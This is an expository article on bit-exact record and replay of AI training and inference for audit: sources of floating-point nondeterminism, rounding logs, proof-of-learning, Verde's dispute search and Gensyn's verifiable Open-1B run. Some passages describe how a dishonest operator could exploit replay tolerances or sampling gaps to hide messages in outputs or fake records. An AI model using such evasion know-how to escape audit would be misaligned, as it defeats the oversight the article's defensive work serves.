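# Bit-exact record and replay of AI training and inference for forensic audit

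## What a replay needs and why identical computations give different bits

Record and replay is a method for running a computer program again exactly as it ran before. During the first run, a recorder logs everything that could differ the next time, and the replay reads those values from the log. Programmers mostly use the method to find intermittent bugs, but researchers have since proposed it for auditing AI. The organisation that trains or runs a model (the operator) logs the work, and a separate party (the auditor) recomputes part of it and compares the result with the recorded one. In a bit-exact comparison, every bit must match, so even a small numerical difference counts as a mismatch.

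An audit of this kind can fail in largely unrelated ways. The replay may not reproduce the original computation. The log may be false or incomplete. Even if everything matches, the auditor may still not learn what they wanted to know, because a model trained on poisoned data replays just as well as one trained on clean data.

### What goes into the log

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes how Mozilla's tool rr records and replays ordinary Linux programs. The method relies on processors being mostly deterministic, meaning that the same instructions on the same data give the same result. The designer draws a boundary around the program, logs everything that enters from outside and every source of chance inside, and lets the processor recompute the rest. In rr, the boundary lies between the program and the operating system. When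 the program reads a file, rr logs the bytes it receives. During replay, rr puts those bytes into memory without opening the file.

Timing is harder to reproduce, because an interruption that arrives a moment later can change what a program does. rr uses counters in the processor to log how far the program had got when the interruption arrived, and delivers it at the same point on replay. rr slowed programs with little parallelism by less than a factor of two.

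Two of rr's simplifications do not carry over to AI. First, rr runs one thread at a time, because threads racing to access the same memory could make results vary between runs. A GPU (the parallel processor that does most AI computation) runs thousands of threads at once. Second, O'Callahan and colleagues assume that programs have bugs but do not try to subvert the recording, and an auditor cannot assume that an operator won't try.

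Training lends itself well to the principle. It proceeds in steps. At each one the computer feeds a batch of text through the model, works out in which direction each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) should move to reduce the error, and moves them. These directions together make up the gradient. Given the state before the step and the batch, everything after is arithmetic, and nobody needs to log arithmetic. The log needs the code, the settings, the data and, from time to time, a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the full training state:

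- the weights;
- the optimizer's memory, typically running averages of past gradients that set the size of each adjustment;
- the state of the random-number generators;
- the position in the data.

The last two are easy to get wrong. *State-Aware Activation Recomputation with Replay Contracts and Selective Preservation* (2026) expresses the requirement that both match as P(B₀, R₀) = (B_T, R_T), where P is the replayed program, B is the bytes in storage, R is the state of the random generator, and the subscripts 0 and T mark the start and end. One extra draw from the generator leaves every stored byte unchanged but changes what the program does next. Even measuring a run can cause this, so the training framework in *The Order Is The Message* (2026) copies the model, optimizer and generator state before each measurement and restores them afterwards. There is also more than one generator to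 track. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the most common AI programming framework, tells users to separately seed PyTorch, Python, the numerical library NumPy and the worker processes that load the data.

Recording the position in the training data takes more than a single number. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could check it. The model's saved data position includes the number of documents taken from each source, the number of passes through each source, the exact state of the generator that picks the next source, and the text left over from the last training example.

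Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, needs a different record. There is no long chain of states to save, but far more of the surroundings matter. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, lists the minimum for reproducing the same output exactly:

- the exact weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units, or tokens, that the model reads) and the template that wraps each message;
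- the raw bytes of the prompt;
- the versions of the serving software, drivers and numerical libraries;
- the hardware model, the number of GPUs and the way the model is divided among them;
- the number formats, and the chosen implementation of attention (the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones);
- whether the server reuses cached work from earlier requests, what the cache held, and the order of requests;
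- the batching rules and the other requests in the same batch;
- the decoding settings, stop conditions and random-number state.

Even the settings that seem minor can change the generated text. In Verma's tests, changing only the attention implementation altered it on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Turning the cache on or off altered it on 34 to 47 percent, while accuracy on a mathematics benchmark hardly changed. An auditor comparing bits would have to account for these differences, even though someone measuring the model's ability could ignore them.

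*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists only five requirements: the hardware model, the exact weights, the division of work among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each pass through the model. The list is shorter because it covers only the arithmetic, not the deliberate random choice of tokens.

Each list is a choice of where to draw the boundary, which rr also had to make. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) ask whether the "input" in "same input, same output" should include the hardware, the software versions and other users' requests. A server that may well be deterministic under that definition looks random to the user if only the prompt counts as input. The broader definition is the useful one for an audit, because the auditor cannot reconstruct anything outside the boundary.

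### Rounding, and why order changes a sum

Models compute in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the consequence with three decimal digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but only three digits fit, so the machine keeps 1250. It rounds like this after each addition, before the next one starts, and so the grouping of a sum can change its result. An extreme case:

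(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum. For example, (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) gives 0.1. Near 1e20 (a one followed by twenty zeros), neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing and the subtraction leaves zero. In the second grouping, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

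AI models mostly use shorter formats, where the effect is larger. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are spaced in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) uses the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 is added earlier, each small number is less than half a step and is lost to rounding, so the total stays at 1. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same answer in both orders here, though not for every sum.

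An error in the last digit can change a language model's output, because the model picks each token by comparing probabilities, and sometimes two candidates are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs on the same question in which one gave "have" a probability of 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, while the other ranked "know" higher. The two texts diverged from there. They ran four models under twelve configurations (two GPU types, two GPU counts, three batch sizes), always taking the most probable token so that no deliberate randomness remained. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, tested on a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. In FP32 both variations disappeared on that test. In training, a changed bit in a weight affects the next step even without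 a near-tie.

### Chance, and conditions nobody wrote down

The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. To add a long column of numbers quickly, a kernel splits the column among many threads and then combines their partial sums. Programmers call this a reduction.

The order of addition can vary by chance between runs if the kernel combines the partial sums by atomic addition. Each thread adds its part to one shared memory location as soon as the part is ready. The hardware guarantees that every part is added, but the order depends on when each thread finishes, which changes with memory traffic, temperature and clock speed. A log of inputs can't recover that order. Combining the parts along a fixed tree keeps the order the same. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs in these studies, offers both methods in its library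 of parallel routines and makes the fixed tree the default. The atomic version is typically faster, particularly on small inputs.

Atomic addition is usually not the cause of variability in language model inference, though many people blame it. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. A typical forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into the next token, contains no atomic addition. Cankaya tested models from several developers in several number formats and traced all the real nondeterminism to certain kernels that unpack weights from a compressed integer format. For one such model, switching to another kernel for the same job eliminated the differences.

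Training is more prone to nondeterminism than inference because it also runs a backward pass to compute the gradient. PyTorch's documentation lists four attention implementations. All four are deterministic in the forward pass, but three are nondeterministic by default in the backward pass. A single setting makes two of those three deterministic and disables the third. The setting also has a mode that prints a warning but still runs the nondeterministic code, so an operator could honestly believe that determinism was on.

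The remaining sources of differing bits are deterministic, so the same conditions produce the same bits. The bits differ because people change the conditions without noticing or never record them.

When a deployed model gives different bits for identical requests, the cause is usually a change in batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, and the numerical library picks a kernel to suit the shape of the combined input. With few requests, it may split each long sum among several cores to keep them busy, whereas with many it gives each core whole sums. This changes the order of addition, which changes the output bits even for a request whose text is the same. The batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, so the variation looks random to the user. Batch-invariant kernels remove this dependence by keeping one order for every batch size, but they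 run somewhat slower.

Some software chooses kernels by timing several candidates on the machine it is running on and keeping the fastest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports one such search on three types of NVIDIA GPU, where all three arrived at the same choice for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for 1 of the 9, because timing noise changed the ranking of candidates with nearly equal speeds. An operator can keep this from affecting a replay by logging the chosen kernel or fixing it in advance, but a log that records only "autotuning on" doesn't identify which kernel ran.

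Individual arithmetic operations can also produce different bits. A processor can compute a × b + c as a multiplication and then an addition, rounding twice, or as one fused multiply-add, rounding once. In three-digit arithmetic, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0 with two roundings, because the product 1.5129 rounds to 1.51, and 0.0029 with one. Compilers choose between the two methods case by case, and Donaghy and colleagues note that the choice varies with the hardware. Processors also handle numbers extremely close to zero differently. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

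IEEE 754, the international standard for floating point, guarantees identical results for addition, multiplication, square roots and fused multiply-add, as NVIDIA explains in its programming guide. It makes no such guarantee for exponentials, which every attention layer needs. NVIDIA's chips approximate exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots using tables stored in hardware. Cankaya found that the results are exactly repeatable but can differ from the correctly rounded values by up to two units in the last place. An auditor who computes these functions more accurately will therefore not reproduce the original bits.

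Software versions matter because a new library can bring new kernels or new rules for choosing them. Cankaya found that a model's internal values differed by 1 to 5 percent between releases 11.8 and 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software, but were bit-identical between 12.8 and 12.9 on the same type of GPU. PyTorch does not guarantee complete reproducibility across releases, or even across individual code changes. Versions can also change without anyone noticing. *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity* (2026), a paper on serving models that simulate interactive worlds, reports a case in its experiments where another package's requirements caused an older numerical library to be installed. The output looked normal, and only a byte-by-byte comparison revealed the problem.

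The bits also depend on the GPU generation. Most of a model's multiplications run on tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products in a single operation. The chip fixes the order of addition within a block, and that order differs between generations. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* quotes official documentation that leaves accumulation order and rounding unspecified. Cooper and colleagues ran identical inputs through NVIDIA's matrix library in 32-bit arithmetic on an A100, an L40S and an H100, three NVIDIA GPUs of different generations. None of seven test cases gave the same bits on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99 percent of the output numbers differed, but by at most a few millionths of the output's scale.

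Large models have to be split across several GPUs, which can also change the bits. If the GPUs each compute part of the same sum, or each compute a gradient that the system then adds together, the reduction order depends on the number of GPUs and how they exchange results. But Cankaya got the same bits when spreading a model's layers in sequence over one, two and four GPUs, because the GPUs passed finished numbers along without adding them together. In training, the number of GPUs can also affect the data, because ordinary data loaders deal out batches in a different order when the number of workers changes, as Donaghy and colleagues point out.

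Differences that look like hardware noise may come from changes in the input. Cooper and colleagues at one point saw up to 37.6 percent of prompts produce different answers on different GPUs, because one model's message template inserts the current date and the tests had run past midnight.

### Same machine, any machine

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits each time on the same machine with the same software. It is reproducible across hardware if it also gives the same bits on different kinds of processor, which is much harder to achieve. A training run can repeat exactly on its own GPUs but diverge at the first step when rerun on a different GPU model.

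If the operator's system is deterministic but not reproducible across hardware, the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software, or a program that imitates each rounding step of the operator's GPU, as *Hawkeye* (2026) does for tensor cores on ordinary processors. If the system is reproducible across hardware, the auditor can use whatever hardware is available, but the operator's original run is slower. NVIDIA says that large sums in its own library take 20 to 30 percent longer when made reproducible, and this figure doesn't cover other operations. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix kernels that avoid tensor cores and fix the order of every operation in advance, and the results matched on all three of their GPUs in all seven cases.

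Verma describes the items in such a record as necessary controls that do not guarantee an exact replay. An atomic addition, or a chip that computes wrongly without raising an error, will break a replay even if the record is complete. The record can still be used to look for the cause.

### Tying the operator to the log

Even if the computation repeats exactly, the auditor still has to know that the log is the one the operator made at the time. Cryptographic tools can help establish this without requiring anyone to store or send every intermediate number.

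A cryptographic hash turns any amount of data into a short value, often 256 bits. Changing one bit of the data gives an unrelated hash, and finding two different inputs with the same hash is computationally infeasible. A hash can therefore stand in for a huge table of numbers. Cankaya proposes hashing one table from deep in the model, at the last token of a long text, as a fingerprint of everything computed before it. A replay must be bit-exact to reproduce this hash, because even tables that differ only after the sixth decimal place have unrelated hashes.

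A commitment is a hash that the operator publishes, or gives to the auditor, before knowing what the auditor will check. The operator cannot later swap the hashed record for another. The hash reveals nothing useful about the record, because the operator mixes in a secret random number that prevents anyone from guessing the content and testing the guess. A commitment does not guarantee that the record is true, since an operator can commit to a false one.

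A Merkle tree lets the operator commit to many records at once. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value is left, and commits to that value. To show later that a record was in the set, the operator supplies the record and one neighbouring hash from each level. For a million records, that is about twenty hashes, and the auditor does not need to see the other records.

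How much checking is enough depends on the operator. An honest operator keeps an accurate log, so any mismatch comes from an unrecorded condition or a faulty chip. A careless operator's log contains unintentional errors, caused for example by the silently downgraded library or the determinism setting that only issued a warning. A third kind of operator, what cryptographers call a covert adversary, cheats only when detection is unlikely. Cankaya designs for covert adversaries. If honest replays often differ by a few bits, the auditor has to accept small differences, and a covert operator can use that tolerance to hide messages in the model's outputs, run modified software, or add unreported requests to a batch.

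Against such an operator the auditor needs a known chance of detection, and random sampling gives one. Let p be the share of false records and k the number the auditor picks at random and replays. One pick misses with probability 1 − p, all k miss with probability (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false and the auditor checks 3,200, P is about 0.96. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than k, so an auditor can police a very large service by recomputing a small fraction of its work. But the formula assumes that replay exposes every false record the auditor checks, and it does not cover work that was never logged. Sampling is also unlikely to catch an operator who cheats rarely. If one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have about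 a 0.3 percent chance of finding a false record.

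## Small models retrained by an auditor on a different type of GPU

For a long time, an auditor who retrained an operator's model on another type of GPU could expect a similar model at best. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained two neural networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU (the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti), and the weights matched bit for bit in every pairing of operator and auditor GPUs. The networks were small even for 2024, and the method did not cover training spread over many GPUs, but the designers of later schemes still compare their work with it.

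In the paper's scenario, a client without GPUs pays an operator to train a model on the client's data, and later becomes suspicious of the model's behavior. The operator may have skipped work to save money, or secretly added data. The client brings in an auditor, who retrains the whole model from the same data, settings and random numbers. "Optimistic" in the title means the client accepts the operator's work by default and checks it only when something looks wrong.

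### The rounding log

Differences in the order of addition first show up in the last few digits of a result, so Srivastava and colleagues had both the trainer and the auditor compute with more digits than the finished model needs and round off the extra ones. Each layer computed in a 64-bit format and rounded its output to 32 bits before passing it on, in both the forward and backward passes.

Rounding alone removes most of the differences between two GPUs, but not all of them. Suppose both round to two decimal places. If one gets 0.73418 and the other 0.73421, both round to 0.73. But if they get 0.73499 and 0.73501, one rounds down to 0.73 and the other up to 0.74, so a difference of 0.00002 becomes a difference of 0.01. A training step rounds millions of numbers. A few will fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary on the two GPUs, and one is enough to make the runs diverge. In the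 experiments, 64-bit training with plain rounding diverged across GPU types, just as ordinary 32-bit training did.

The operator fixes this by logging which way it rounded such numbers, so that the auditor can round them the same way. Copying every direction would cause errors, though. If the operator gets 0.73001 and rounds down to 0.73, while the auditor gets 0.72999 and rounds up to 0.73, they already agree, but copying "down" would give the auditor 0.72. So the operator logs a direction only when a number is far from its rounded value, and therefore close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. Otherwise it logs "ignore".

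Let ε be the gap between neighbouring numbers in the target format, d the largest difference between two GPUs' results, and τ the distance from the rounded value beyond which the operator logs a direction. Then τ has to satisfy

d ≤ τ ≤ ε/2 − d

If τ were smaller than d, the operator would sometimes log a direction for a number like 0.73001 and mislead the auditor. If τ were larger than ε/2 − d, the operator would fail to log some numbers that straddle a boundary. A suitable τ exists only if d is at most ε/4, which Srivastava and colleagues take as their upper bound on d.

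Many layers allow a higher threshold than that. To find a layer's limit, Srivastava and colleagues fed it random inputs on two GPU types, collected the results that the GPUs had rounded differently, and searched for the highest τ that would have caught all of them. The limit was 0.305 of the gap for convolutions, which add up many products, and 0.499 for normalization layers, almost at the boundary.

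A higher threshold turns more entries into "ignore". Every number still gets an entry, but long runs of the same entry compress well, which saved a modest amount of space. Most of the reduction in size came from packing the entries more tightly. Each entry has only three possible values, so five entries have 243 combinations and fit into one byte.

The two test cases were ResNet-50, an image classifier trained from scratch on 50,000 small pictures, and GPT-2, an early language model fine-tuned on Shakespeare.

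| Per training step | ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) | GPT-2 (117 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Log, one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log, five entries per byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| Log, packed and zipped | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Roundings the auditor had to correct | about 25 | about 21 |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Operator's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

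The slowdown looks tolerable, at 1.2 to 1.4 times for the operator and 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor, although the paper lists the extra time for higher-precision arithmetic among its limitations. Storage is the bigger problem. ResNet-50's log takes 96 MB per step, about as much as the network's 23 million weights in 32-bit format (92 MB). The full run made 100 passes through the pictures in batches of 64, or about 78,000 steps, so its log would come to about 7.5 TB.

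The auditor needed almost none of the rounding log, correcting about 25 of some 456 million numbers per step, but the operator can't tell in advance which 25. Coarser rounding puts the rounding boundaries further apart, so the two GPUs' results less often fall on opposite sides of one. With six fewer bits, the auditor had nothing to correct in either test, but these were only two tasks, and a single exception in a longer run would break the match. Srivastava and Boneh later co-wrote *Hawkeye*, which identifies the storage a rounding log requires as its drawback and does without one.

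Random numbers caused a separate mismatch. Given the same seed, PyTorch's generator produced the same list on every GPU type Srivastava and colleagues tried, up to a length of 40,960. The list from one older GPU differed at a length of 40,961, and the list from the RTX 2080 Ti differed at 69,633, because the generator divides long requests among parallel threads. The researchers avoided this mismatch by requesting long lists in shorter pieces.

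The auditor follows the log, so a dishonest operator has some influence over the auditor's result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this influence is too small to plant a chosen behaviour, because the operator would still have to use the agreed data and settings. Changing the GPU type moved the final weights by a distance of about 1.1, while shuffling the training data moved them by 133. Srivastava and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work.

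The main alternative in 2024 was a cryptographic proof of correct training, which doesn't require trusting an auditor or showing them the model, but it was very slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes for one step on 16 images with a 10-million-parameter network. Their own method took 6 seconds on a similar task.

### Finding the step in dispute

If the auditor's model differs from the operator's, a client who can't train models can't tell whether the auditor or the operator is at fault. Srivastava and colleagues adapted a procedure from blockchain research that narrows the disagreement until a judge with little computing power can settle it.

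During training, both sides hash their weights at regular intervals and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the root hashes match, all the hashed weights match too, and the audit is over. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes further down the tree.

Suppose a run has 1,024 steps with a saved state after each, and the operator tampered with step 700. The parties first compare the hash that covers steps 1 to 512. It matches, so the first disagreement must lie between 513 and 1,024. The hash for 513 to 768 differs, so they continue inside that range. Each round halves what is left:

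- rounds 3 to 5: 641–768, 641–704, 673–704
- rounds 6 to 8: 689–704, 697–704, 697–700
- rounds 9 and 10: 699–700, then 700 alone

A million steps would take twenty rounds. At the end, both sides agree on the state after step 699 but disagree on the state after step 700, so the judge reruns that one step. The rerun also exposes an auditor who makes a false accusation. An operator who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

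Binary search saves work for the judge but not for the auditor, who must first retrain the entire model. It also requires exact replay, because if two honest parties' results differed by even one bit, the search would lead the judge to a harmless rounding difference.

### Accepting a near match

Three years earlier, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had concluded that nobody could replay a whole training run exactly. They wanted a way to prove that someone had done the work of training a model, for instance in a dispute over a stolen one. In their scheme, the operator saves the weights every k steps and records which data went into each batch. For each pass through the data, the auditor picks the intervals in which the weights changed most, reruns them from the saved states, and accepts a result within a distance δ of the recorded one.

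The tolerance δ has to be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured the error as a fraction of that distance, using ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Replaying one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001. Replaying the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same data order, gave 0.955, so the replayed model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. PyTorch's deterministic settings only reduced the error to 0.569.

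They also proved that the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, assuming that hardware noise is a fresh random draw at every step. A rounding log stops that noise from affecting the result, so the argument for impossibility no longer holds.

Proof-of-learning has a practical advantage in storage. Jia and colleagues found that saving the weights about once per pass through the data was enough, and many operators do that anyway. Srivastava and colleagues say their log for GPT-2 takes less than 1/140 of the space that proof-of-learning needs, but they are comparing it with saving 2.78 GB at every step.

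The tolerance makes this check weaker than an exact one, because it accepts every result within δ instead of a single result for each interval, including many that the declared training could never have produced. The auditor also starts each check from the operator's saved state, so small deviations in successive intervals can add up without any one of them exceeding δ. *Hawkeye* objects more generally that nobody has shown "small enough" differences to be harmless when an operator exploits them on purpose. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which proof-of-learning checks accepted false transcripts.

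Checking only the largest changes is risky as well. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ranked the steps of 7-billion-parameter fine-tuning runs by how unusual their reported losses and weight changes looked. The top group contained 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which the operator had skipped the update. Their system therefore also samples at random from all the steps and requires an exact match. In separate tests, they reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

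*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) still uses a tolerance, but compares gradients instead of weights, because later parts of the update can mask a deviation. It replays honest training on different GPUs to measure how large the differences normally get. It then sets a limit for the whole distribution of differences, because a single overall distance can hide a change to a few weights. With fixed settings, fewer than 0.5 percent of honest intervals failed the check. All the shortcuts tested exceeded the limit, and deliberate manipulation that stayed within it was too weak to change the targeted predictions.

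Su and colleagues report that rounding logs have 4.75 times the verification overhead of their own scheme and need about 1,149 times the storage. Part of the gap comes from their test case, in which the operator trained only 25 million weights of a 4-billion-parameter model, while a rounding log would have had to cover every layer. Based on these figures, tolerances are still a reasonable choice where low overhead matters most. However, they give the client a weaker assurance, based on evidence that certain attacks failed under a limit that may need recalibrating whenever the model, software or hardware changes.

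Other methods combine replay with a different kind of evidence. Proof-of-training-data checks for signs that the model briefly memorised its most recent batches, and *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds compact sketches of the weights to occasional replays.

### Several providers and a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) keeps the exact comparison and the search for the first disagreement, but removes the need for a trusted auditor. It comes from Gensyn, which also trained OPEN-1B and wants to let people rent computing power from strangers. The client gives the same job to two or more providers, trusting none of them, and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee works out who is wrong. The client can be the referee, because refereeing takes so little computing power. The client is sure to get the correct result as long as at least one provider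 is honest, but will accept a false result if all of them return the same one.

The search first finds the training step where the runs diverge, then the operation within it. Hashing the full training state after every step would be slow (about 15 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model on the processor tested), so the providers save perhaps 20 checkpoints over the whole run. The referee compares the checkpoints' hashes to find the first segment that ends differently. The providers rerun that segment with 20 finer checkpoints, and repeat this until one step is left. The reruns add 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on, which is less than 6 percent of the original run's work.

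Within that step, each provider lists every operation with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first entry that differs. The referee often doesn't need to run anything. If the providers name different operations, the referee checks them against the model the client specified. If their inputs differ, the referee traces the disputed input back to the saved state or earlier operation it came from. If both providers report the same operation and inputs but different outputs, the referee runs that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

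Honest providers with different GPUs still have to get the same bits. Arun and colleagues rejected rounding logs, partly because of their size and partly because the differences between GPUs aren't guaranteed to stay within the surplus digits. The threshold search also lacks this guarantee, since it calibrates τ on a sample of inputs. Verde instead uses RepOps, a library that makes every GPU do arithmetic in the same order.

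Running every job twice at least doubles the cost. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a cheaper arrangement in which one provider does all the training and another reruns a single interval, chosen at random after the first has committed to its checkpoints. A penalty much larger than the payment for the job is meant to make cheating irrational even if detection is unlikely. Gensyn already uses Verde in Judge, its service for checking evaluations made by AI models, and acknowledges that a verified output may still be wrong. With OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues applied reproducible arithmetic, previously used to resolve disputes between hired providers, to a public training run in which outsiders can check any step.

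## Open-1B: a language model whose every training step can be checked

Gensyn published Open-1B in September 2026, with enough material for an outsider to recompute any part of its training. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens of public text and code. Training took 29.5 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, spread across six machines (nodes) with eight GPUs each. Donaghy and colleagues released the finished model, the dataset, the training code, a checkpoint from every hundredth step and a hash for every step. They also released an audit program that runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and CPUs.

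An auditor checks a training step by replaying it from the state before it and comparing the hash of the result with the published hash. Each step starts from the state in which the previous one ended, so if every step matches, the whole run matches, from the random starting weights to the finished model. The auditor needs no rounding log because the cluster and the auditor's machine round the same numbers in the same order.

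### Arithmetic that every machine can repeat

Open-1B's arithmetic comes from RepOps, the library behind Gensyn's Verde system. RepOps performs operations in a fixed order, even where another order would be faster on a given chip. Arun and colleagues also rewrote functions such as the exponential and the sine for it. Ortega, Decker and Boneville, who describe the library in a Gensyn product for running models, say it rounds the key functions correctly, meaning to the representable number nearest the true value.

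RepOps never uses fused multiply-adds; it disables them on CPUs and calls separate multiply and add instructions on GPUs. It also makes every machine replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, as Apple's GPUs do. Donaghy and colleagues treat it as a general rule that getting the same bits from a set of machines means making them all behave like the least capable one.

An ordinary processor divides and rounds correctly, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by a precomputed reciprocal, so the last digit can differ unless the divisor is a power of two. For most of Open-1B's training run, the cluster averaged gradients over six batches on each GPU and then over six nodes, so the cluster and the audit program both multiply by the same stored value of 1/6.

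RepOps uses a counter-based random number generator, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i. No thread depends on what another has drawn, so the numbers are the same however many threads share the work. This avoids the mismatched random numbers that Srivastava and colleagues ran into. Open-1B's starting weights come from this generator. After that, only the order of the data is random, because the designers did not use dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) or similar techniques.

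Most of the heavy multiplication in Open-1B uses 8-bit integers. Integer addition is exact unless the total overflows, so (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), and a GPU can add the products in any order on its fast tensor cores. Only the conversions to and from floating point need a fixed procedure. One gradient in the attention layers, which ordinary kernels often compute with atomic additions, uses 64-bit fixed-point numbers for the same reason. On one node, the 8-bit version ran about 1.8 times as fast as a RepOps version in 16-bit BF16.

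The low precision also made training less stable. In one attempt, the 8-bit attention code produced gradients of zero for part of each attention layer, and another part of the network slowly grew to compensate. In another, the model learned the spacing of its 8-bit grid, following an existing method, and the spacing drifted until rounding error dominated the weights. Donaghy and colleagues responded by recalculating the spacing from the current weights at every step, which took about 2 percent of the step time. Engineers usually treat such problems with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the errors average out, but that would have required building the counter-based generator into the optimizer.

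### The same text in the same order

To reproduce a training step, an auditor needs the same text as well as exact arithmetic. Donaghy and colleagues define the training data as one numbered sequence of windows, so the order of the text doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. Each window holds 4,097 tokens. The model reads the first 4,096 and has to predict the token after each one, so the window needs one extra token at the end.

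The sequence depends only on the seed 42 and the lists of data files. One random generator picks which of four public sources supplies the next document. Others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The seeds for the shuffling include a hash of the source's name. The loader computes this hash with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash that always gives the same value for the same name, because Python's built-in hash function can give a different value each time a program starts.

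Only once the order is fixed does the system divide the windows among GPUs. With R GPUs, window m goes to GPU r if

m mod R = r

Each training step uses the same windows regardless of how many GPUs share the work. On 48 GPUs, the first GPU gets windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. On 24 GPUs, it would get windows 0, 24, 48 and so on. An auditor with one device processes every window in the step. The number of GPUs has to divide the work evenly, or some sit idle. For most of the run, a step used 1,152 windows in batches of four, which gave each of the 48 GPUs six batches.

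### Replaying 48 GPUs on one device

The cluster sums gradients at three levels: over the six batches on each GPU, over the eight GPUs in a node, and over the six nodes. Most clusters leave the last two sums to NVIDIA's communication library NCCL, whose order of addition depends on the number of GPUs and how they are connected. When Donaghy and colleagues computed a node's sum on a single device, their result was within about one part in a hundred billion of NCCL's, but a bit-exact audit requires the two to be identical.

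Their replacement separates moving numbers from adding them. Within a node, each GPU is responsible for one slice of the gradient. The GPUs first send each other their versions of every slice, which changes no bits, and each GPU then adds its eight versions in numerical order. Between nodes, the system adds in pairs, and then adds the pairs. With n₁ to n₆ as the totals of the six nodes, the order is

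((n₁ + n₂) + (n₃ + n₄)) + (n₅ + n₆)

The audit program does the same work in sequence. For a typical step:

1. It loads the state before the step and reconstructs the windows that each GPU received.
2. It plays the part of the first GPU, computing the gradients for its six batches one after another, multiplying each by 1/6 and adding them up.
3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in the node, adding each result to a running total in order, and multiplies the total by 1/8 to get n₁.
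4. It repeats this for the other five nodes and combines the node totals in the order above.
5. It multiplies the result by 1/6, updates the weights and hashes the new state.

The program adds the node totals in pairs, like carries in binary counting. As soon as n₂ is ready, the program adds it to n₁. It then keeps n₃ until n₄ arrives, adds those two, and adds the result to the sum of the first pair. It writes unpaired totals to disk, so it never holds more than two totals in memory, however many nodes the original cluster had.

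### Checking all 80,957 steps

Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Most steps covered 4.72 million tokens, but Gensyn used a smaller batch (3.15 million tokens) for the first 4 billion tokens and a larger one (9.44 million) for the last 40 billion.

One node processed 42,100 tokens per second when it wasn't hashing. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years for all of the steps. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps, much as users of open-source software might each inspect one module.

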